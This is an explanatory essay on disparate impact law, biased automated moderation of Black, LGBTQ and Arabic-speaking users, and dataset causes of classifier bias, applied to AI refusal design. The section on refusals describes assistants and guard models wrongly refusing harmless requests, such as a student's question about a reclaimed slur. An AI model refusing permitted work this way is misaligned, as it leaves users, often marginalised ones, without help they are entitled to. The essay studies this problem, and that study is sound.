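# What a decade of disparate impact in platform moderation teaches about designing model refusals

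## What do disparate impact, content moderation and model refusal mean?

Disparate impact is the unequal burden that a seemingly neutral rule or system places on one group, whatever its makers intended. The idea comes from American employment law, but it also applies to content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, hide, label or demote what its users post. Since about 2017, researchers, journalists and platforms' own staff have documented automated moderation wrongly removing the speech of Black, LGBTQ and non-English-speaking users, often because the software misread a dialect or took a reclaimed slur for an attack. A model refusal is a related decision, in which an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini declines to do what a user asked. The platforms' experience may or may not be a good guide to designing refusals.

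### Unequal effect without intent

An employer who turns women away because they are women discriminates intentionally, which lawyers call disparate treatment. An employer who requires every worker to lift 100 pounds may not intend to exclude women, but the rule will exclude more women than men. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the lifting example and says such a rule is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

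Claims based on effect alone go back to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly restricted Black workers at a North Carolina plant to its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the all-white departments. The company dropped that policy in 1965. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment, the company began to require new employees who wanted to work outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high school diploma. The required scores would have screened out about half of all high school graduates. White employees hired before the diploma requirement continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotions.

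The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, although the timing looks suspicious, and the Supreme Court did not need to find one. It ruled for the workers because both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate and the company had not shown that either was significantly related to job performance.

Under Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, a disparate impact claim has three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel described them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion otherwise hostile to the doctrine. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing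 that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. The Constitution's limits on governments are looser than Title VII's limits on employers. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another.

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed every agency to give low priority to enforcing it. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal money, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

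On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional. In the Office's view, unequal results matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. It mainly argues that an employer who can lose a lawsuit over statistics alone will start making decisions by race to keep the statistics even. Its example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored the others. Within a month the Departments of Transportation and Labor had also dropped disparate impact from their funding rules, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

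The statute has not changed. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and under state and local law. But the EEOC may rescind the interpretive portions of its guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rule doing so in November 2026, effective January 2027.

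These questions of liability also affect measurement. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes employers who now find it harder to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. To keep liability and measurement separate, disparate impact here means a measurable pattern in which a system's errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, but not how a platform treats a user's post or how an assistant answers a question. A gap in error rates therefore proves neither a breach of law nor prejudice. The three-step test is still a decent way to think about such a gap: find the component that causes it, ask whether that component is useful, and look for a replacement that works as well with a smaller gap.

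### How a platform moderates a post

Moderation starts with a written rule, such as a ban on attacking people for their religion. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so software sorts them first, usually with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) breaks the construction of a classifier into stages. Developers collect posts, people label each one under written guidelines, software turns the text into numerical features, and a model learns to predict the labels. The classifier then gives each new post a score. Perspective, a service built by Google, was long the standard automated tool for comment moderation. It scored text for toxicity, roughly the chance that a comment is rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

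A platform turns scores into decisions by setting thresholds. Suppose it deletes every comment that scores above 0.9 and sends those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. A comment at 0.85 goes to a reviewer, but if the platform lowers the deletion threshold to 0.8, the same comment is deleted without human review. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent posts. Under-protection is the failure to catch real harm, especially harm aimed at a group whose language the system interprets poorly. A group can suffer from under-protection and wrongful removals at the same time.

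The reviewer applies the written rule to whatever the software has flagged. This work is low-paid and often disturbing (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*). If the reviewer agrees with the flag, the platform removes the post and, in a well-run system, sends the author a notice that names the rule. The author can then appeal for a second decision. In practice, platforms delete some posts based on the software's score alone, and they can demote a post without telling its author.

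### Where a refusal can arise

Any of several layers of an assistant can produce a refusal, for example when a student asks how the word "queer" turned from an insult into a name that many people choose for themselves. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues note in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* that developers disclose little about how these layers work.

Trouble can begin when developers filter unsafe text out of the training data. If the filter removed every page that contained a slur, the model may lack the history it needs to answer well. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which includes teaching it to decline certain requests. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also uses a written set of principles in training. A model trained to decline requests for slurs may also decline a question about one. The operator, the business that builds a product on the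 model, can add its own instructions. A company that sells a homework helper for young children might instruct the assistant to avoid sexuality altogether.

Many assistants also have a guard model, such as the widely used Llama Guard, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. If it labels the student's prompt unsafe, the assistant may never process the question. If it labels the draft answer unsafe, the student sees a stock apology instead. Of all the layers, the guard model is most like the platform classifier, and it can use the same kind of score and threshold. But Proebsting and colleagues observe that in generative AI such a filter is often the last step, and blocks text automatically where a platform might have sent it to a reviewer. The developer can also limit or suspend an account after repeated flags.

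It is hard to tell from outside which layer produced a moderated reply. Lipphardt and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models and found that moderated replies arrived faster and were about half as long as the others. They took this as a sign of early filtering, and they may be right, but a one-sentence apology is short and quick to produce whichever layer caused it.

A hard refusal is an explicit statement that the assistant will not help. A soft refusal leaves the task undone without openly declining, as when a user pastes in a letter and asks for a summary, and the assistant replies by asking for the letter. Counting only hard refusals therefore misses many cases where the assistant doesn't help. Lipphardt and colleagues study a wider category, soft moderation, which also includes partial answers, referrals to helplines and outright falsehoods, so their counts cover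 more than soft refusals. They found that commercially available models missed too much soft moderation, and they built their own detector.

A refusal is wrongful when the request is harmless or when the developer's own policy allows it. Researchers also call this over-refusal. By that definition, even the homework helper's refusal is wrongful, since the student's question is harmless. But that refusal results from a business's deliberate choice, so retraining the model might not help.

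### Dialect and reclaimed words

African American English (AAE; some papers write AAVE or AAL) is a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. In AAE, "she be working Saturdays" means that she usually works on Saturdays, while "she working" means that she is at work now. The "be" marks a habit, so using it for a single occasion would be a grammatical mistake. Neither sentence is rude, but Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that moderation classifiers tended to rate AAE as more offensive than other English.

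Reclaimed language consists of slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves for solidarity, humour or pride. A mild example is "queer", which is affectionate in "so proud of my queer family" but an insult when a stranger shouts it from a car window. The meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom and why, and a classifier that receives only the text has little information about any of these.

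### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that a system wrongly flags, removes or refuses. For example, if groups A and B send an assistant a total of 990,000 harmless requests, and it refuses 1% of group A's and 3% of group B's, its false positive rate is three times as high for group B.

| | Harmless requests | Wrongful refusals | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
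| Group A | 891,000 | 8,910 | 1% |
| Group B | 99,000 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Both | 990,000 | 11,880 | 1.2% |

The overall rate of 1.2% doesn't show that group B makes 10% of the requests and receives 25% of the wrongful refusals. Group A sends nine times as many requests, so the average is closer to its rate. Lowering the overall rate can make the imbalance worse. If the developer halves group A's rate to 0.5% and leaves group B's at 3%, wrongful refusals fall to 7,425 and the overall rate falls to 0.75%, but group B's share of wrongful refusals rises to 40%. Proebsting and colleagues therefore calculate a rate for each group and divide it by the overall rate, which gives 2.5 for group B in the original example. Auditors can also use other ratios.

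The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of refusals that are wrongful. If the same assistant also received 10,000 harmful requests and refused them all, its false positive rate would still be 1.2%, but 11,880 of its 21,880 refusals, or 54%, would be wrongful.

The rate also doesn't capture under-protection, which has to be counted separately. An assistant that refused nothing would score a perfect zero for both groups while helping with all 10,000 harmful requests, including any that targeted group B. Proebsting and colleagues chose a one-sided measure because they were studying the suppression of acceptable speech.

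## Whom did automated moderation wrongly silence, and how is that known?

The best-documented complaints come from Black users, transgender users, drag queens and Arabic speakers. Few of these complaints come with a false positive rate, because calculating one requires seeing both what a platform deleted and what it left up, then judging which posts were acceptable. Platforms rarely let outsiders do this. Researchers have instead run public tweets through a public scoring tool or asked users what they lost, and journalists have relied on leaked documents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once paid a consultancy to review its moderation from the inside. Some of the most-quoted numbers from this work don't measure errors.

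### Facebook's rules in 2017

In June 2017 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published slides, recreated from internal documents, that Facebook had used to train its content reviewers. One slide had a question about which of three groups Facebook protected from hate speech: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Facebook deleted slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack only when they targeted people for protected traits such as race, sex or religion. It called a group defined partly by an unprotected trait a "subset" and gave users more latitude to attack it. Age was not a protected trait at the time, so black children were a subset.

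Under this rule, Facebook left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, because the post targeted only a subset of Muslims. Facebook removed a post in which Didi Delgado, a Boston poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and it disabled her account for a week. The reviewers seem to have applied the rule correctly both times, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped Delgado. The rule treated every race alike, but people who write about racism often generalise about white people, so they were more likely to break it.

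Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, said that policies for a global community would not always produce perfect outcomes. According to ProPublica's follow-up investigation, *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, Facebook made age a protected trait after the article. Facebook still allowed attacks on poor children because poverty remained unprotected.

Other removals look like mistakes. Leslie Mac, who ran a subscription service to fund Black activism, wrote a post telling white people that their silence about public racism was violence. Facebook locked her out, then apologised and restored her account after the news site TechCrunch reported it. ProPublica gathered more than 900 posts from readers and asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of them. Facebook admitted that its reviewers had been wrong on 22 and defended 19. Most of the 49 complaints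 were about hateful posts that Facebook had left up, and only a few were about legitimate posts that it had deleted.

Readers sent in posts that they thought reviewers had judged wrongly, so 22 out of 49 is not an error rate. The slides are strong evidence of what the rule was. The posts illustrate its effects but are not evidence of how often those effects occurred.

### What Facebook's own staff found

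People made most of these decisions in 2017. From mid-2019, Facebook also let software delete hate speech without first sending it to a reviewer. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) used internal documents to describe the results in the Washington Post article *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. During the June 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms the software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". It removed slurs against Black people, Jews and transgender people less often.

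The Post's reporters later found an even more lopsided figure in an internal document from April 2020. Roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to takedown consisted of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men, according to their article, which the Press Herald reprinted in 2021. The period the figure covers is unclear.

The 90% figure describes whom the posts attacked, not who wrote them. It includes a white teenager's "men are pigs" as well as a Black woman's complaint about a racist employer. It would show that Black users lost more posts only if they wrote a disproportionate share of these comments. This is plausible, given how many Black users said that Facebook deleted their posts about racism, but Dwoskin and colleagues reported that the company did not collect information on whether some groups had more content removed than others. Meta did not announce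 that it would look into whether its platforms treat users differently by race until November 2021, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021).

Facebook had begun investigating these complaints by 2017. Its Black employees pushed for a study called Project Vibe, for which an outside firm interviewed Black users in their homes in New York, Washington and Charlotte. One hypothesis was that Black users were losing faith in Facebook because they thought it enforced its hate-speech policy unfairly. Mark Luckie, a former manager who took part, told Dwoskin and colleagues that the results were so unflattering that the company did not want them to circulate. Facebook said it shared the analysis more widely in 2020 and followed up on many of the proposals.

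In October 2020 engineers told a small group of staff that the software would no longer automatically delete contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Such comments still broke the rules and users could still report them, but the change meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. By then some users had changed how they wrote. Lace Watkins, who ran a 10,000-member page on anti-racism, had learned to type "wipipo" instead of "white". Removal statistics don't include posts that users reword to avoid deletion or never write.

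In 2019 Facebook's researchers studied an automated system for disabling Instagram accounts and found that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* attributes the figure to one former and two current employees who spoke to NBC News. They said managers told the researchers to stop the work and not to share it with colleagues. According to Business Insider, Facebook replied that the methodology was flawed and that it had since set stricter standards for analysing bias.

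Outsiders can't say who was right about the method without seeing the study. The researchers had to guess users' race from their behaviour on the app, and such guesses are sometimes wrong. More importantly, the 50% refers to disabled accounts, and press reports don't say how many of those had broken the rules. The findings are valuable because Facebook's staff could see data that no university researcher could. But the public has only the fragments that insiders chose to pass on, and Facebook's denials are just as hard to check.

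### Drag queens' tweets and the Perspective score

Perspective is a public tool, so researchers can test it without special access. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, a study from the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used it to score the tweets of prominent American drag queens. It rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

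One of the tweets was by the drag queen Darienne Lake, who wrote "So proud of this bitch" about someone appearing on American Idol. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, an insult that the context makes inoffensive. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) describes how drag queens use such insults to bond and to toughen themselves against real attacks. The paper points out that a stranger who sees the same words on Twitter may not be able to tell them from a real insult, and that even someone new to drag might mistake the joke for malice.

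The comparison with white nationalists is weaker evidence than the individual tweets. Perspective scores rudeness, so it can correctly give a politely worded racist tweet a lower score than a friendly one full of swearing. The mistake is treating the score as a measure of harm. Dias Oliva and colleagues read the tweets and found words that usually offend but meant something else among LGBTQ speakers. A high score would mislead a moderator in those cases. The study involved no deletions, so it supports a prediction about what a platform would do if it relied on Perspective, but doesn't show what Twitter did.

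Later work by Rebecca Dorn and Lee Kezar of the University of Southern California tested for error more directly. They collected non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ slurs, had gender-queer people annotate them, and gave them to five language models. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024) reports that the models did worst on slurs that queer speakers had reclaimed, and that some were right less than 24% of the time. Because people who know the usage had already judged the posts harmless, a flag counts as a false positive. However, this is a laboratory result on examples chosen because they are hard.

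### What users say they lost

Surveys can record actual removals, at least as users remember them. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They oversampled transgender people, members of racial minorities and conservatives.

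| Participants | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | no significant difference by race | 16% |
| White | no significant difference by race | 10% |

The differences for transgender people and conservatives remained after the researchers controlled for age, income, education and other traits, as did the difference in lost accounts between Black and white participants. Gay, lesbian and bisexual participants who were not transgender did not report disproportionate losses, and neither did people of colour who were not Black.

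These findings depend on what participants remembered and whether they felt wronged. Someone who accepted a removal as fair would have answered no, and someone who lost fifty posts counts the same as someone who lost one. The survey also can't distinguish groups that platforms treat differently from groups that post more or post about riskier subjects.

Haimson and colleagues therefore asked what the lost posts contained. They analysed answers from 207 transgender, Black or conservative people who had lost content or accounts, and checked the descriptions against the sites' guidelines as far as they could. Among 70 conservatives, 14 described posts that the researchers judged clearly false, often about Covid-19, and 10 described nudity or adult material that broke the rules. One man had written that he hated LGBT people. Among 66 transgender participants, 14 had material removed as "adult"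 although it seemed to follow the guidelines, compared with two conservatives. One had posted a photo on Tumblr with their chest taped flat, which the site allowed. Another said that a site had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. Of 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one conservative.

The researchers concluded that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black participants often lost posts that followed them or fell into a grey area. The contrast is informative, but it depends on the judgement of coders who never saw the posts, only descriptions by the people who had lost them. The researchers disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. Some of the grey area may also come from the rules. Ten transgender participants had lost posts that insulted or criticised a dominant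 group, such as men or white people, and a reviewer could have correctly deleted some of those under Facebook's 2017 rules.

### Unequal removals and unequal errors

Suppose groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts, and 200 of A's and 800 of B's break a rule against medical misinformation. In each group, the platform removes 90% of the posts that break the rule and wrongly removes 1% of the acceptable ones. Group A loses 278 posts, 98 of them wrongly, and group B loses 812, 92 of them wrongly. Group B loses nearly three times as many posts, yet an acceptable post has the same 1% chance of removal in either group.

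The reverse can happen too. If group A breaks the rule 400 times and group B 100 times, and the platform catches every violation but also removes 100 acceptable posts from A and 400 from B, each group has 500 posts removed. The removals look fair, although an acceptable post from group B is about four times as likely to be removed.

To tell these situations apart, researchers need a measure of rule-breaking that doesn't come from the platform's own decisions. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) used one in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter was 4.4 times more likely to suspend pro-Trump users than pro-Biden users, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. But the pro-Trump users had shared far more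 links to untrustworthy news sites. This difference in sharing remained when the researchers used trustworthiness ratings from politically balanced groups of people and from panels made up only of Republicans, which addresses the objection that liberal fact-checkers decide what counts as untrustworthy. The researchers found similar patterns in data from 16 countries.

A later analysis found a similar pattern without relying on fact-checkers. X, formerly Twitter, lets users attach corrections called Community Notes to posts, using a system based on agreement among people with diverse views. Users flagged 2.3 times more posts by Republicans than by Democrats as misleading, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025).

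Mosleh and colleagues showed that a neutral policy could produce a large gap in suspensions, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias, but they did not prove that Twitter was unbiased. A test of bias would compare how often Twitter suspended users on each political side who had broken no rule.

The same caution applies to groups that attract more sympathy. The 50% figure from Instagram and the 46% from the transgender participants are gaps in outcomes, just as the 4.4 is. Wrongful removal is a more likely explanation in the transgender case because there is additional evidence for it, namely the descriptions of permitted posts and the tests in which models misread reclaimed slurs. Research on how classifiers rate AAE provides further evidence for Black users. These sources don't yield a single error rate, but they make it hard to believe that differences in behaviour fully explain these gaps.

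### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinian users complained that Meta was suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR (2022) interviewed staff and affected people, examined individual cases and analysed internal data.

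It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, while failing more often to remove Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate before anyone had reported them. The Arabic classifier was probably also less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to review them.

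Some of these restrictions came from a human mistake and a written rule more than from classifiers. A contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. People on Instagram and Facebook were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta's rule against praising designated terrorist organisations also affected Palestinians more, because Hamas governed Gaza and the rule had no exception for praising such a group's work in government. A Palestinian who praised a Hamas-run public service could break the rule without supporting violence.

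BSR found no sign that Meta had intended to harm any group and called the result "unintentional bias", which is close to the legal idea of disparate impact. It had much better access than any survey, and it looked for mistakes as well as removals. Still, Meta supplied the data and paid for the work, and BSR published no error rates because it judged the data unfit for formal disclosure. It also had no figures on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Counting errors per user is also a weak measure, because someone who posts about a war ten times a day will have more posts wrongly removed than someone who posts once, even when the classifier is equally accurate for both. The finding that Meta made serious mistakes against Arabic speakers is convincing, but the size of the difference remains unknown.

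### The same groups left exposed

Many people who complained of wrongful removals also complained that platforms ignored the abuse they received. Malkia Cyril, who ran two Black Lives Matter pages on Facebook in 2016, gave them up after relentless harassment that included death threats. According to the Post investigation in the Press Herald, Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that 55% of the content users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

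The researchers also showed 75 examples of hate speech to more than 10,000 users. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. White conservatives the team visited in Southern states largely agreed with the ratings. But the software was catching common, milder remarks about men and white people.

This was partly because Facebook was trying to avoid wrongful removals. It had decided not to let its software automatically delete many slurs, because the software couldn't easily tell an attack from friendly use within a community. That protected people who had reclaimed a slur, but it also left up more attacks that used the same slur.

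In December 2019 the researchers were ready to propose that the software automatically remove hate speech only when it targeted Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or mixed-race people. Direct threats against anyone would still come down, and users could report the rest. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected the main changes in February 2020. Two people familiar with the debate said the executives feared the system would protect some vulnerable groups over others. An internal document prepared for Kaplan also raised the possibility of a backlash from "conservative partners". Facebook's stated reason was that the plan would have ended automatic removal of some real hate speech, including claims that women are inferior. That objection has some force, because the plan would have reduced automatic protection for women and Mexicans.

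Marginalised users do not want weaker moderation across the board either. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ participants were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. Raising a platform's deletion threshold might spare drag queens' jokes but leave many LGBTQ users with more comments they find toxic.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured both how often moderation systems flag harmless messages and how often they miss harmful ones. They tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling them apart. One system made the most errors of both kinds in the same language. They also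 found that when researchers report only false positives, a language that a system handles very badly can appear to be the most fairly treated, because a system that flags almost nothing produces few false positives.

### Moderation since January 2025

In January 2025 Kaplan, by then Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company's software would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, instead of looking for every kind of violation. For lesser violations, Meta would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. Meta also loosened its rules on what users may say about immigration and gender.

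Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and harassment rose slightly. Fewer mistakes should benefit the people whose harmless posts the software used to delete, but the total could halve while one group's error rate stayed the same. Relying more on user reports is also risky. Haimson and colleagues cite earlier research in which users flagged photos that offended their personal norms, which could be sexist or homophobic.

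In November 2024 Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it, as BSR had recommended. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors, but gives no before-and-after error rates in its final update on the review. The company counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented.

Meta has dropped work on two other measures that would have made unequal treatment easier to see, citing limited resources and other priorities. One was to tell penalized users more precisely how their post broke the rules, which Meta says it already does in the vast majority of cases. The other was to track how much hate targets people with particular protected characteristics, for example how much is antisemitic or Islamophobic. Without such figures, it is hard to see how Meta could tell whether its lighter enforcement has exposed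 some groups to more abuse than others.

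## Why did moderation classifiers misread dialect and reclaimed words?

Classifiers misread dialect and reclaimed words mainly because of the examples they learned from. Researchers searched for posts that contained offensive words, paid strangers to label them without showing who had written them or to whom, and trained software to reproduce the labels. Software can do this well by learning which words tend to come with a bad label, without learning how people use them. Perspective, for example, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses this pair to introduce a study that traced the problem to the labels.

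### Collecting posts by keyword

Antigoni-Maria Founta and others estimated that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain as few as ten examples. Researchers who need thousands of examples therefore search for tweets containing words that are likely to appear in abuse. The Davidson dataset (Thomas Davidson and others, 2017) began with a search for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. Labellers judged only 17% of its 24,783 tweets to be neither hateful nor offensive. The Founta dataset (2018), with about 100,000 tweets, combined a random sample with negative-sounding tweets that contained Hatebase terms.

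A keyword search collects more posts from some communities than from others. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) re-examined five datasets, including Davidson's own, which was collected by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a hate speech lexicon. African American English (AAE) was over-represented in Davidson's dataset because a few Hatebase terms common in AAE appeared on Twitter much more often than the others. One was the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. It appeared in 2.25% of tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and in 0.15% of tweets by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for language typical of white neighbourhoods.

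Group names can cause the same trouble, because people who attack a group usually name it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages used by Google's Jigsaw unit to train a toxicity classifier. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. Since about one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were probably toxic. A classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not on this data, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

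### Labelling without context

The people who labelled the Founta dataset saw the text of each tweet but not the user's profile or the surrounding conversation. About 48% of them were in Venezuela. Davidson and colleagues note that the dataset's creators did not consider whether this affected the labels, or whether all the workers understood English well enough.

Sap and colleagues tested whether labels varied with dialect. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using software that other researchers had built by matching the locations of millions of tweets with census data on race. In the Davidson dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the "offensive" label at r = 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the Founta dataset, the correlation with the "abusive" label was 0.35. Almost all the correlations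 remained when the researchers removed tweets containing particular words, one word at a time, so no single slur accounted for them.

A correlation alone doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because a keyword search might have picked out the rudest AAE tweets. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Three separate groups of online workers each gave every tweet five ratings. The control group saw only the text, another group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the last saw the author's likely race. Workers said whether anyone could find the tweet offensive, scored as 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes.

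The AAE tweets averaged a score of 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in each of the other two. The share of outright yes answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the likely race. Workers were less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally. The control group averaged 0.33 on that question, and only information about race lowered the score significantly, to 0.25.

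This is good evidence that the same words get different labels depending on what labellers know, but weaker evidence that knowing the dialect alone changes the label. The instructions for the two informed groups also stated that certain words, including the "-a" form of the n-word, are harmless in AAE or when Black people say them, which gave workers a strong hint about the expected answer. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have answered so as not to seem prejudiced. The experiment also doesn't establish which ratings were correct, because that would have required AAE speakers to judge the tweets.

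### What classifiers learned from the labels

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The one trained on the Davidson dataset wrongly labeled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. The one trained on the Founta dataset wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

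The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (AAE) (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Labellers had marked nearly every AAE tweet in that dataset as offensive or hateful, so a classifier could match their labels almost every time by flagging every AAE tweet. A developer who checked only the accuracy for each dialect would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

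The lopsided labels also make the 46.3% less precise than it looks. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) divided the data in the same way and found that 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion had a toxic label, leaving only 49 without one. An error rate based on 49 tweets could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. Even 32% would be more than three times the rate for white-aligned English, and Xia and colleagues think the true rate may be higher than measured. If labellers wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, the error is scored as a correct prediction.

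Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of ordinary, unlabelled tweets. One set came from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, so the researchers did not have to guess it from vocabulary. The classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive when its author was African American. To interpret this as bias, the researchers assumed that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. They say that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. The assumption is reasonable, but the results on unlabelled tweets depend on it, unlike the 46.3% figure, which counts only tweets that labellers had judged acceptable.

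Davidson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with five datasets: the Davidson and Founta datasets, one by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, one by Waseem alone and one by Jennifer Golbeck's team. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each dataset and applied it to 1.1 million tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English.

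| Training data | Label | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

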